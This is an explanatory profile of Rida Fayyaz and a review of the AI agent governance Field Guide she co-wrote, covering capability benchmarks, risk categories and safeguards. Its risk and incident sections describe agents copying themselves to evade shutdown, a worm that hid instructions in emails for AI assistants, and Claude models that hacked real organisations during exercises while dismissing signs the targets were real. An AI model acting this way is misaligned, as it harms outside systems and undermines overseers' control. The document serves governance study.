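# Rida Fayyaz: career and work on governing AI agents

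## Who is Rida Fayyaz, and how did she come to write about AI agents?

Rida Fayyaz works in AI policy and has a background in engineering. Her best-known work is *AI Agent Governance: A Field Guide*, a report she wrote with Jam Kraprayoon and Zoe Williams. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a nonpartisan think tank, published it in April 2025. An AI agent is an AI system that can pursue goals in the world with little or no human instruction about how to do so. Most of today's agents run on a foundation model, a large, general-purpose AI model such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Software around the model, called scaffolding, gives it tools, memory and a way to act. Agent governance is the technical, legal and policy work of preparing for a world in which many people and organisations use capable agents.

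Kraprayoon, Williams and Fayyaz treat agency as a matter of degree. An image classifier, which only labels pictures, has very little, while Operator, a system OpenAI previewed in January 2025 that could use a computer on a person's behalf, has a good deal more. The authors place systems on this scale using criteria from earlier papers: how complex and loosely specified a system's goals can be, how open-ended a setting it can work in, whether it acts on its surroundings directly or only gives information to a person, and how well it copes with surprises.

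Ordering a book online, one of the paper's example tasks, shows roughly how an agent's parts work together. The foundation model breaks the job into smaller steps and selects the first. It produces only text, so it cannot open a web page on its own. It writes a request, the scaffolding carries it out and returns the result, and the model may then change the plan. The model's short-term memory is the text it can take in at once. For anything longer, the scaffolding usually keeps a database. Some systems also divide the work among several agents. If a chatbot gives bad advice, a person still has to act on it before anything happens, whereas an agent may already have placed the order, and its user may not know how. Much of the case for treating agent governance as a separate field starts from that difference.

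### From engineering to public policy

Most of what is publicly known about Fayyaz's education and early career comes from IAPS's four-sentence profile, *Rida Fayyaz*. She has a combined seven years of experience in technical project management at Tesla and Apple. IAPS doesn't give her dates of employment, her job titles, or the products she worked on at either company.

She also holds a Master's in Public Policy from the University of California, Berkeley, and had recently graduated when IAPS wrote the profile. According to UC Berkeley's *Public Policy*, an archived university guide for 2018–19, the degree took two years full time, with a policy internship in the summer between them and a policy analysis project in the second year. It emphasised the practical side of making policy and carrying it out. Details may have differed when she attended.

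Her final thesis was already about AI. She worked on it with The Future Society, an AI governance organisation, and its purpose was to create a roadmap for engaging with US federal policymaking on the regulation of large language models (LLMs), the foundation models that work mainly in text. "Roadmap for engagement" sounds more like a plan for taking part in lawmaking than a proposal for what the law should be. That reading is tentative, because it relies on one sentence from IAPS and the thesis itself does not seem to be online.

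The Future Society supports national AI policies and global AI governance initiatives, according to *Niki Iliadis*, a Federation of American Scientists (FAS) profile of one of the society's researchers. In Europe, the society contributed to the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models and ran a public consultation to bring civil society into the preparations for the AI Action Summit in Paris. Caroline Jeanmaire leads its Washington team, according to IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, which introduces her as a mentor. The society and IAPS have worked together for some time. Three people in Fayyaz's group of fellows spent their fellowships on projects with The Future Society and then took jobs there.

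The last sentence of her IAPS profile comes closest to explaining why she moved from technology companies into policy. It describes her as "passionate about responsible innovation" and as wanting to use her experience in both sectors to help shape ethical and safe AI practices. Fellowship profiles tend to use this kind of language, so it isn't good evidence of a detailed position on AI risk.

### The first IAPS fellowship

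IAPS was still a young organisation when it advertised for its first fellows. In the call, published by On Think Tanks as *AI Policy Fellowship*, it described itself as "a remote-first think tank of aspiring wonks" who were trying to work out which risks from advanced AI might matter most. It wanted ten people for projects on the governance of frontier models, the most advanced models of the day, with a deadline of 18 March 2024. A more recent IAPS page, *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI*, is much more formal. There, IAPS says it produces policy research for policymakers and industry leaders, on everything from current models to possible superintelligence. It divides its work among frontier security (AI-related threats to national security), compute policy (access to the chips and data centres that advanced AI needs) and international strategy.

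Another version of the advertisement, Net Impact's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) AI Policy Fellowship*, lists the dates as 8 July to 11 October 2024 and the pay as $15,000 for full-time work. Fellows would spend the first two weeks together in Washington, where they would meet the IAPS team and its partner organisations and settle on their projects. They could then work from most countries. Anyone could apply, but IAPS expected the strongest candidates to be early- to mid-career professionals who wanted to go into AI policy. Fayyaz, with seven years in industry and a new policy degree, fits that description well.

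IAPS took twelve fellows, two more than it had advertised for. They included a former US government foreign affairs analyst doing a doctorate at Princeton, a cybersecurity adviser who had worked for the mayor of Los Angeles, a Harvard computer science student, and a co-founder of an organisation that runs introductory courses on AI. Their projects ranged from federal procurement of AI to how far world powers can monitor each other's AI development. The programme has since grown, and IAPS expects to select up to 45 fellows for the round that starts in February 2027. Each will follow either a research track or a more hands-on policy track.

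Fayyaz spent her three months on AI agents. Going by IAPS's summaries, nobody else in the group studied them. Her work included "creating a taxonomy of AI agent safeguards", or classifying the measures that might keep agents safe. IAPS does not name her supervisor, describe the taxonomy further, or explain how she chose the topic. It lists her as a "2024 Fellow", and there is no sign that she joined its permanent staff.

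After the fellowship she returned to the technology industry, this time to work on AI. IAPS reports that she started as a Senior Technical Program Manager in Responsible AI at Microsoft, the company's name for its work on making and releasing AI systems safely. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes an updated internal standard with requirements for "agentic capabilities", meaning a system's capacity to carry out multi-step tasks with tools and data. These requirements are clearly related to her fellowship topic, but neither IAPS nor Microsoft has said publicly which products or rules she works on. Apart from the Field Guide, no publication or public post of hers on AI policy has come to light.

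### The making of the Field Guide

The Field Guide came out at IAPS on 17 April 2025, six months after the fellowship ended, and was posted on arXiv, an open server for research papers, on 27 May. On the accompanying web page, *AI Agent Governance*, IAPS describes the report as an accessible guide to an emerging field and society as "largely unprepared" for large numbers of agents. The report runs to about fifty pages before its appendix. It opens with two invented futures, one where society has prepared for agents and one where it hasn't, then covers what agents could do at the time, what might go wrong, and what people could do about it.

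Both of Fayyaz's co-authors belong to IAPS. Jam Kraprayoon, a senior researcher on its Frontier Security team, works mainly on agents. According to IAPS's *Jam Kraprayoon*, his work covers agent governance and the overlap between advanced hacking capabilities and autonomy. He has a background in politics and public administration, holds degrees from Oxford and the London School of Economics, and previously worked at the Asian Productivity Organization and the Effective Institutions Project.

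Zoe Williams is the institute's managing director and oversees its three research teams. She used to lead the Frontier Security team, according to IAPS's *Zoe Williams*, and an apparently older profile, FAS's *Zoe Williams*, lists her as acting co-director. Her earlier career looks more like Fayyaz's than Kraprayoon's. She managed analytics and product teams in the technology industry, and one of her larger projects was a natural language processing (getting computers to handle human language) research effort involving 13 teams on four continents. So two of the report's three authors had spent years running technical projects before they turned to policy. This may partly explain the report's practical bent, although none of them has said so.

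Kraprayoon, Williams and Fayyaz described what agents could do by compiling other researchers' test results rather than running their own experiments. They drew their catalogue of safety measures from a literature review and expert interviews. They did not claim that the catalogue was complete, and they warned that most of the measures were untested. Their main contribution was to group the proposals by intended outcome.

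Work on the report continued well after Fayyaz's three months ended. The authors collected their test results in December 2024, and the finished text cites research from as late as March 2025. It is unknown how much of this later work she did.

The Field Guide thanks eight people for their comments: Matthew Burtell, Alan Chan, Chris Covino, Shaun Ee, Clara Langevin, Cullen O'Keefe, Cristina Schmidt-Ibáñez and Ollie Stephenson. It notes that taking part does not imply agreement with the findings. Chan is the lead author of several papers the Field Guide relies on, including proposals to give agents IDs and to build shared infrastructure for them. O'Keefe has written on sharing the gains from AI, in work the Field Guide cites, and on AI agents designed to obey the law, an idea also included in its catalogue. Covino had been one of the twelve fellows alongside Fayyaz and was due to stay on at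 IAPS as a part-time adviser. Comments from people who know the proposals well are useful, but they are not the same as a review by sceptics of the field.

Sources credit the report differently. The copy on arXiv lists all three authors, with Fayyaz last, but the institute's own research catalogue lists Kraprayoon as the sole writer of *AI Agent Governance*. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, discusses agents in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Its footnote for the Field Guide also names only Kraprayoon, so a reader would not learn there that Fayyaz worked on it. ITU's passage follows the Field Guide fairly closely. It describes agent governance as still "in its infancy", a phrase from the Field Guide, and repeats the complaint that only a handful of researchers are working on safeguards while investment in agents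 speeds up.

Neither IAPS nor any of the three authors appears to have said who wrote which part of the Field Guide. Fayyaz built a taxonomy of agent safeguards during her fellowship, and the Field Guide centres on a taxonomy of agent "interventions", its term for any measure meant to prevent, reduce or manage the risks. The second taxonomy may well have grown out of the first, but neither IAPS nor the authors appear to have said so, and Kraprayoon was working on the same subject. It is safest to treat the Field Guide's arguments as the joint views of all three.

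## What does the Field Guide say agents can do and what could go wrong, and has it held up?

The Field Guide, published by Kraprayoon, Williams and Fayyaz in April 2025, described agents as useful, unreliable and improving quickly. Some of the scores it relied on were already out of date, and agents have since improved faster than the trend it cited. Its account of the risks has held up better than its numbers, though events have tested only parts of that account.

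Open-ended goals and unexpected situations, which the Field Guide uses to judge how agentic a system is, were also where agents of the time struggled. The authors divide an agent's abilities into reasoning and planning, memory, tool use, and work with other agents, and they reported problems with most of these:

- **Reasoning and planning.** In one machine-learning test, agents tried a lightly modified version of a standard design 84% of the time, although it suited the task badly. Agents also found it hard to recover from failures, and some got stuck in repetitive loops.
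- **Tool use.** Agents often struggled with anything visual, such as finding the right button on a screen.
- **Work with other agents.** Some agents didn't understand which information only they had.

### How good were agents in 2024?

The authors measured progress with benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. Their summary table carries the label "as of December 2024", and a longer version appears in the appendix. These are some of the results:

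| Benchmark | What it tests | Best agent listed | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Everyday assistant questions that take several steps | 15% | 92% |
| WebArena | Tasks on websites | 14.41% | 78.24% |
| OSWorld | Tasks on an ordinary computer | 12.24% | about 72% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real, reported software problems | 53% | not given |

Other tests found that agents struggled with longer tasks. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that agents did about as well as skilled people on tasks that take a person around 30 minutes, but completed fewer than 20% of those that take an hour or more. On RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research problems, agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the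 agents. However, an eight-hour RE-Bench run cost about $123 for an agent and about $1,855 for an expert.

The table's December 2024 date is misleading because its GAIA and WebArena scores were already more than a year old. They belong to GPT-4 agents and come from the 2023 papers that introduced those benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified is easier to check because it has a public leaderboard. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that the highest-scoring known agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 62.2% on the leaderboard in 2024. The Field Guide's 53% is for a different agent using the same model.

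OpenAI's o3 had reportedly scored even higher on SWE-bench Verified, at 71.7%. Kraprayoon, Williams and Fayyaz quote that score in their text but leave it out of the table. They also put the next-best agent at 48.9%, which contradicts the 53% in their table. So the table understated what agents could do on that benchmark, and probably on GAIA and WebArena too. A footnote partly makes up for this with newer results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including 81.2% on TAU-bench, a test of conversations with customers. The appendix puts GPT-4 below 50% on the same test.

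The old scores weaken the Field Guide's main point less, that agents managed short tasks much better than long ones, because it rests mostly on the METR and RE-Bench results from 2024.

### Why are long tasks harder?

The Field Guide's main explanation is that errors compound. If an agent can fail at any step, or if one mistake can ruin the whole plan, a longer plan is less likely to work.

The authors don't put numbers on this, but a simple illustration (not theirs) shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a task has 100 steps, the agent's chance of success is the same at each step whatever happened before, and it can't recover from an error. Its chance of finishing is then its reliability per step, multiplied by itself 100 times:

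- at 99% per step, 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37, or about 37%;
- at 99.9% per step, 0.999^100 ≈ 0.90, or about 90%.

An agent that is 99% reliable on each step has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, the task can be about 693 steps long. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore makes the feasible task about ten times as long, even though reliability on each step rises by only 0.9 percentage points.

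The argument is considerably weaker if agents can correct their errors. If the 99% agent corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes, only one step in 1,000 leaves an uncorrected error, and its chance of finishing rises to about 90%. Kraprayoon, Williams and Fayyaz expected reasoning models to improve somewhat in this way, because they do more computation before answering and so might backtrack more often.

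Errors also probably aren't independent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run were a coin toss, an agent would succeed all six times on only one task in 64. Many failures therefore seem to come from something the agent can't do, and retrying won't help much with those.

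### Has progress kept to the forecasts?

METR summarises an AI agent's ability as a time horizon, the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. To estimate it, METR times professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the human time to the agent's chance of success, and finds where that chance is 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours, because agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can do.

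The Field Guide's claim that the length of tasks agents can complete was doubling every seven months comes from Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. That rate now looks too slow. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and doubling every seven months would have brought them to only about seven hours by November 2026. The summary on IAPS's web page, which says the limit was doubling "every few months", has held up better than the Field Guide's figure.

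The exact horizons are much less certain than the trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's tasks had become too easy to show differences between the best models, and METR called measurements above 16 hours on that set unreliable. The 27-hour figure comes from newer, harder tasks.

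Two reanalyses help show how reliable these numbers are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time therefore doesn't mean the underlying ability is growing at a steady rate.

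There is more disagreement about what the horizons mean for ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared them with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, extrapolations from METR's results gave task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the METR figures from a separate index of model ability, so the ratios depend partly on how well that index matches METR's tests, though gaps this large are hard to dismiss.

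METR's own work also suggests that agents are weaker where success is hard to check. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kraprayoon, Williams and Fayyaz had warned that good benchmark scores could make agents look more capable than they are, because a benchmark needs clearly defined problems and answers, while real research often has unclear goals and slow feedback.

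The Field Guide also cites Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues as forecasting scores of 90% or more on SWE-bench, Cybench (a set of hacking challenges) and RE-Bench by the end of 2026. That isn't quite what they predicted:

| Benchmark | Forecast level | Central date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 90% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench | 90% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
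| RE-Bench | score of 1 (human expert level) | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

A score of 1 on RE-Bench means an agent matches the experts, but it could still improve well beyond that, since Pimpale and colleagues took the highest achievable average to be about 1.67. The first two dates also assume well-designed scaffolding. With the forecasters' own simple scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved only about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, roughly half of what the best public agent solved with the same model. They expected agents with simple scaffolding to reach 90% only in January 2028.

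METR's results suggest that the RE-Bench forecast was about right or too cautious. By March 2026, agents had nearly exhausted METR's older task set, which includes the RE-Bench problems. By November, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation tasks. This evidence is indirect and doesn't show whether agents reached exactly 90% on SWE-bench Verified or Cybench on time. The forecasters had warned that their method left out the gains from reasoning models and might be too conservative, which fits the faster progress since.

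### What could go wrong?

The Field Guide sorts the risks from agents into malicious use, accidents and loss of control, security risks, and wider effects on society. In each case the danger depends on both how capable the agent is and what it has access to, such as a bank account.

**Malicious use** is the most straightforward risk. A chatbot might explain how to carry out a cyberattack, but a capable agent could find the weakness, break in and steal the data on its own, so the attacker would need much less skill. The evidence in early 2025 was mixed. Researchers had easily got around agents' safeguards and had them help with cybercrime and fake passports, but the UK's AI Safety Institute had found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved fewer than half of the hacking challenges at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The Field Guide doesn't name anyone who doubts this risk in general.

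Seven months after the Field Guide came out, Anthropic, which makes Claude, published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which described a real spying operation that the company had detected and stopped. The operation was close to what Kraprayoon, Williams and Fayyaz had warned about.

**Accidents and loss of control** range from ordinary mistakes to AI systems that nobody can stop. One example in the Field Guide is an Air Canada chatbot that wrongly told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. A tribunal held the airline responsible. The case is a weak example of an agent failing, since the chatbot only gave information and the customer acted on it.

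Loss of control could happen gradually, as organisations hand more decisions to agents until their staff no longer have the expertise to take those decisions back. It could also happen through "rogue replication", in which agents copy themselves, obtain computing power and evade shutdown. The Field Guide acknowledged that some people found such scenarios implausible, without saying who, and considered them unlikely with the agents of the time. It suggested watching for early warning signs, such as models that hide their aims, exploit loopholes in their training or speed up AI research.

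The closest test so far came from Anthropic's safety testing. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during hacking exercises. In September it disclosed a fourth and published a fuller analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

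In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target in its exercise. An internal research model stopped when it worked out that its targets were real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran parts of that test.

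At first Anthropic treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly described their surroundings as simulated. It later decided this was too generous, because the models had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When Anthropic edited the record to make the real-world setting clearer, Mythos 5 acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly went ahead anyway, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

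The models caused real damage, but this wasn't the loss of control that the authors feared most. Anthropic found no attempt to hide what the models had done, no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the exercise. The incidents support the Field Guide's point about access, since the same exercises would have been harmless without an internet connection. They give less support to its advice to watch for warning signs, because Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

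Agents can also take unauthorised actions online without a configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, as it is now called, in which Mythos 5 did this after the testers had deliberately given it internet access. Other developers have had similar problems, and METR has investigated a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

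Another of the Field Guide's warning signs, faster AI research, may have begun to appear. METR found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America. This is hard for outsiders to judge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation.

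**Security risks** come from attacks on agents. Attackers have more ways into an agent than into a chatbot because an agent reads outside material, stores information and uses other software. The Field Guide's example is Morris II, an AI worm that researchers built. It hid an instruction in emails, and AI email assistants that read the instruction passed it on to others. The Field Guide names no one who doubts this risk. Anthropic's 2026 incidents aren't much of a test of it, because the agents were the intruders and nobody had hijacked them.

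**Wider effects on society** might appear only once agents are common. The Field Guide discusses mass unemployment, the concentration of power and a less familiar risk called "hyperswitching". If millions of people let AI assistants choose their bank or supplier, a small difference in price could make all of them leave a company at once, like a bank run. Some researchers expected AI workers to make economic growth about ten times faster, but the Field Guide also cites Rinehart and other critics, who replied that AI might stall, struggle with physical work or prove hard to connect to physical production. A handful of failed hacking tests can't settle that dispute, and longer time horizons on software tasks don't answer the objection about physical work.

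## How does the Field Guide propose to govern agents, and what has been tried since?

Kraprayoon, Williams and Fayyaz propose five kinds of measures, which include technical, legal and policy ones. Governments and companies have since adopted similar measures, mostly those that a single organisation can put in place alone, but this isn't good evidence that the Field Guide influenced them.

### Why treat agents separately?

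The authors accept that ordinary concerns about AI, such as safety, fairness and accountability, apply to agents too. They give four reasons for extra work:

- A user may not know how an agent did a task, or whether it did it at all. Questions of loyalty and authority therefore come up, much as they do when one person hires another to act for them.
- Agents work through outside tools and services, so the companies that run those services can also influence what agents do.
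- Agents deal with one another, and may collude, clash or pass on each other's errors.
- Agents could help with governance, for example by monitoring other agents that act too fast for people to follow.

The last reason is the most speculative. The Field Guide intends this role for "trusted" agents, but working out which agents deserve trust is a large part of the problem.

Liability is a good test of how much agents differ from other AI systems. Product liability works best when harm can be clearly traced to a product's design. An agent may make hundreds of connected decisions over a long period, which makes it harder to tell a design fault from poor supervision or from behaviour that nobody planned. Yet the Field Guide says these difficulties "remain conceptually similar" to those of other AI systems. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media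 Development Authority (IMDA), likewise describes the risks as familiar ones that appear in new ways. On this view, agent governance mostly extends existing work. The third reason is probably the best argument for something new, because tests of one agent at a time can miss what happens when several interact.

### Where can a safeguard go?

Technical measures can apply to the foundation model, to the system built around it, or to the wider ecosystem of websites, payment services and other agents.

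Suppose an agent mustn't spend more than $500 without asking (this example isn't from the Field Guide). At the model layer, the developer trains the model to ask first. At the system layer, the scaffolding holds back any larger payment until the user approves it. At the ecosystem layer, the bank declines the payment. The bank's limit still works if the model fails to ask, but the bank knows much less about what the user wanted. Laws and guidance can support all three. The Field Guide's examples include a legal requirement for every agent to have a unique ID.

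The five kinds of intervention cut across these layers:

| Kind | Aim | Who would mainly carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Agents act in line with the values and interests of their principal, the person or organisation they act for, and people have grounds to trust that they do | Developers, mostly during training |
| Control | External limits prevent harmful actions | Organisations that deploy agents, providers of tools and services, and sometimes users |
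| Visibility | People can observe and understand what agents can do and what they have done | Developers, deployers and tool providers |
| Security and robustness | Agents withstand attacks and cope with difficult conditions | The Field Guide doesn't assign this to anyone in particular |
| Societal integration | Institutions can handle accountability, inequality and concentrated power | Lawmakers, standards bodies and industry |

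### Alignment and control

The main alignment method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they rated highly. The Field Guide predicted that this would work less well for agents. Researchers had found that a model trained to refuse harmful requests in a chat was easier to misuse when it ran a web browser. People also find it harder to judge a long, complex task than a single reply.

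One proposed addition is to match an agent's attitude to risk to its principal's. In an invented example, John, a freelance designer, signs up with FinanceBuddy, an AI financial adviser. He fills in a survey about his goals, investment experience and feelings about market swings. His answers suggest he is moderately cautious, so FinanceBuddy calibrates its risk assessments to match. When the market later rises, FinanceBuddy finds several promising but volatile investments, and it offers John a balanced portfolio with only a small share in higher-growth stocks.

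The Field Guide allows the agent to match the attitudes of its users, its developers or both, but the example leaves out the difficult cases, where these conflict. A client might want to gamble with savings that the developer, worried about being sued, would prefer to protect. A survey is also weak evidence of how John would react to a real loss.

The Field Guide also warns that well-aligned agents can fail as a group, but it misreports its main evidence. It says two self-driving cars, one following American rules and the other Indian rules, crashed in 77.5% of simulations. That figure comes from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), in which Hammond, Chan and colleagues counted blocked ambulances, not crashes. They trained one language model to move right for an emergency vehicle and another to move left. A third model described simulated road scenes in words, and the two trained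 models each chose an action, such as changing lane. Their choices blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), compared with two of 40 (5%) for models without this training.

Hammond and colleagues call this a simple experiment that may not reflect real driving. It shows that two agents can each follow a sensible rule and still get in each other's way, although that is unsurprising when the rules are opposites. It doesn't measure how often self-driving cars would crash. One remedy, if there is time, is for one agent to announce its move so that the others can follow. The Field Guide suggests training agents together, which has helped some agents establish shared conventions and switch between them.

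Control measures are for cases where alignment fails. The simplest is a shutdown mechanism, which might stop an agent after a set time or number of actions. A sudden stop could itself do damage if other systems depend on the agent, so the Field Guide also proposes that agents be able to wind down in an orderly way. Its example is Sentinel, an AI moderator that starts flagging legitimate posts about a new law as extremist. Sentinel's internal checks detect a rise in flagged posts without a matching rise in user reports. It then stops removing posts, switches to observation and sends a summary to the human moderators, who correct its settings.

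Sentinel is a slightly odd example of an external limit because the shutdown depends on the agent's own checks. These might catch an honest mistake, but would be much less reliable if the agent were trying to avoid shutdown. Another proposal in the Field Guide suits that case better. It assumes the agent may be deceptive and uses a separate, trusted monitor to flag and filter its behaviour.

The Field Guide also suggests restricting an agent's tools, for example by denying it access to bank accounts, and building ways to undo its actions, a little like a bank voiding a fraudulent payment. This needs both a technical means of reversing an action and a way for people to request it. Some actions, such as sending a confidential email, can't really be undone, so it makes more sense to require approval for them beforehand.

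### Visibility and security

An agent ID would identify an agent and give details such as its developer, purpose, test results and any past incidents. In the Field Guide's example, a freelance writer receives a persuasive email that seems to come from a possible client. An icon in the header links to the sender's ID, which shows that the sender is an AI marketing agent. She can look up its developer before deciding whether to reply. This helps when an agent's operator follows the rules, but a scammer has an incentive to omit or forge the ID. Email providers or others would therefore also need to check IDs and treat unidentified agents with suspicion.

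Activity logs record an agent's inputs and outputs, including its exchanges with tools and other agents. Investigators can use them to reconstruct an incident, and the Field Guide suggests more detailed logs for riskier activities.

The Field Guide's security measures include staged access, which it illustrates with Zer0, a fictional agent that finds unknown weaknesses in software. At first only vetted security experts can use it, so they can protect critical infrastructure. Once fixes are in place, a wider group of researchers gets access under strict agreements. Eventually the public gets a limited version. The delay gives defenders a head start, but only if attackers can't get a similar agent elsewhere in the meantime.

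Sandboxing means running an agent in an isolated environment with restricted permissions and checking whatever goes in or out. Anthropic's 2026 incidents showed that telling a model it has no internet access does not replace a technical barrier.

### Societal integration and the AdGent case

Technical measures can't settle who should pay for harm or who should benefit from agents. The Field Guide therefore includes schemes to give people broad, perhaps universal, access to agents, so that the gains don't all go to a few owners. It also proposes law-following agents. Developers would align these agents to a specific set of laws, and regulators would require them to do so. The authors fear that agents may otherwise be loyal only to their users and treat the law as an obstacle.

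The Field Guide gives its most detailed example for liability. A marketing firm uses AdGent, a fictional advertising agent, to promote a new financial product. AdGent writes the adverts and chooses websites based on the engagement it expects. Extremist sites attract a lot of engagement, so it places adverts there, which damages the financial company's reputation and causes public outrage.

Investigators then examine all three businesses. They find that the marketing firm gave appropriate guidelines and the financial company approved the general strategy, but the developer hadn't tested AdGent well enough for biases and unintended associations. Although the developer never intended these placements, it is held mainly responsible and has to compensate the financial company.

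The story skips over the evidence that such a verdict would need. At a minimum, investigators would probably want:

- the marketing firm's instructions and settings, to check that it hadn't caused the problem itself;
- a record of what the financial company approved and what it knew about likely placements;
- AdGent's log of each placement, including the sites it considered, what information it had about them and the engagement it predicted;
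- the developer's test results from before release, and a rerun of the same version of AdGent to see whether a reasonable test would have revealed the flaw.

Without the placement log, investigators might not be able to tell whether AdGent ignored extremist content or received a wrong description of the site. If there were no tests, people could easily conclude in hindsight that the developer should have known.

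The Field Guide calls the flaw "unforeseen" and points out that the law often depends on whether someone could have foreseen the harm. Here the developer probably could have, since unsuitable websites are an obvious risk for an advertising agent. If no reasonable test would have found the flaw, the same verdict would need a stricter rule, under which developers pay even when they have been careful. The Field Guide doesn't choose between these rules. A stricter one would give injured companies more certainty but might discourage developers from releasing useful agents.

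### How well does the scheme hold together?

The Field Guide acknowledges that most of the measures are untested. It also notes that one measure can serve several aims. Sandboxing, for instance, is listed under security but also works as a form of control. According to the Field Guide, visibility and control can also conflict with security and privacy. AdGent's logs might help establish blame, but they could also contain customers' data, and more detailed logs would be more useful to a thief.

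Law-following agents fit the categories least well. The Field Guide describes them as a specific form of alignment work but lists them under societal integration. This placement makes sense because the laws come from democratic institutions and regulators would have to enforce the requirement to follow them. But it means that the categories partly reflect who sets the goal, as well as what the measure achieves. This matters little for a catalogue of ideas, but it could matter more if a company or regulator used the five categories to divide up responsibilities, because two teams might each leave the same work to the other.

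A bigger gap is that the scheme doesn't specify which agents need which measures. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, start with the agents instead, grading each one on its autonomy, its efficacy (how much it can affect its surroundings), the complexity of its goals and its generality (the range of tasks it can handle). They combine these grades into a profile for each of four systems, including the Go-playing program AlphaGo and Waymo's self-driving cars.

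Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that rules which ignore such differences will burden simple agents needlessly or leave powerful ones with too little oversight. The Field Guide also treats agency as a matter of degree, but doesn't apply this idea to its interventions. The two approaches work well together because a profile could show how much oversight an agent needs, and the Field Guide's catalogue could offer ways to provide it.

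### What have governments and companies done since?

Singapore launched its framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. It recommends that organisations limit risks in advance, keep people accountable, use technical controls and help users act responsibly, according to the announcement by the country's digital ministry (MDDI), *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law explains in *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

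The May 2026 version has a lot in common with the Field Guide. IMDA advises organisations to give agents only the tools they need, log their actions and have a way to take them offline. Each agent should have a unique, verifiable identity linked to a supervising agent, a person or a department. Users may set their own limits based on their appetite for risk, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount. This is close to the FinanceBuddy idea but relies on an external check instead of training. The framework's further reading list doesn't include the Field Guide, and both documents draw on a wider literature, so these similarities don't show that the Field Guide influenced the framework.

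The framework also includes case studies from real companies, whereas the Field Guide had to use invented ones. Dayos, a business automation company, scored its internal IT requests by how serious a mistake would be, whether it could be undone and whether a person could realistically check the work. An agent now handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, with the user's confirmation and an audit every two weeks. It diagnoses the problem for another 30%, but an engineer has to approve the fix. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

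This is close to what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend, which is more oversight where the stakes are higher. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees, but the case study gives no error rate, so it is better evidence that such a scheme is practical than that it is safe.

IMDA also acknowledges that existing identity systems still struggle when an agent acts for several people or creates agents of its own. It warns that human approval can fail too, because people tend to stop checking a system that is usually right. Its framework therefore recommends regular audits of the human reviewers as well as the agents.

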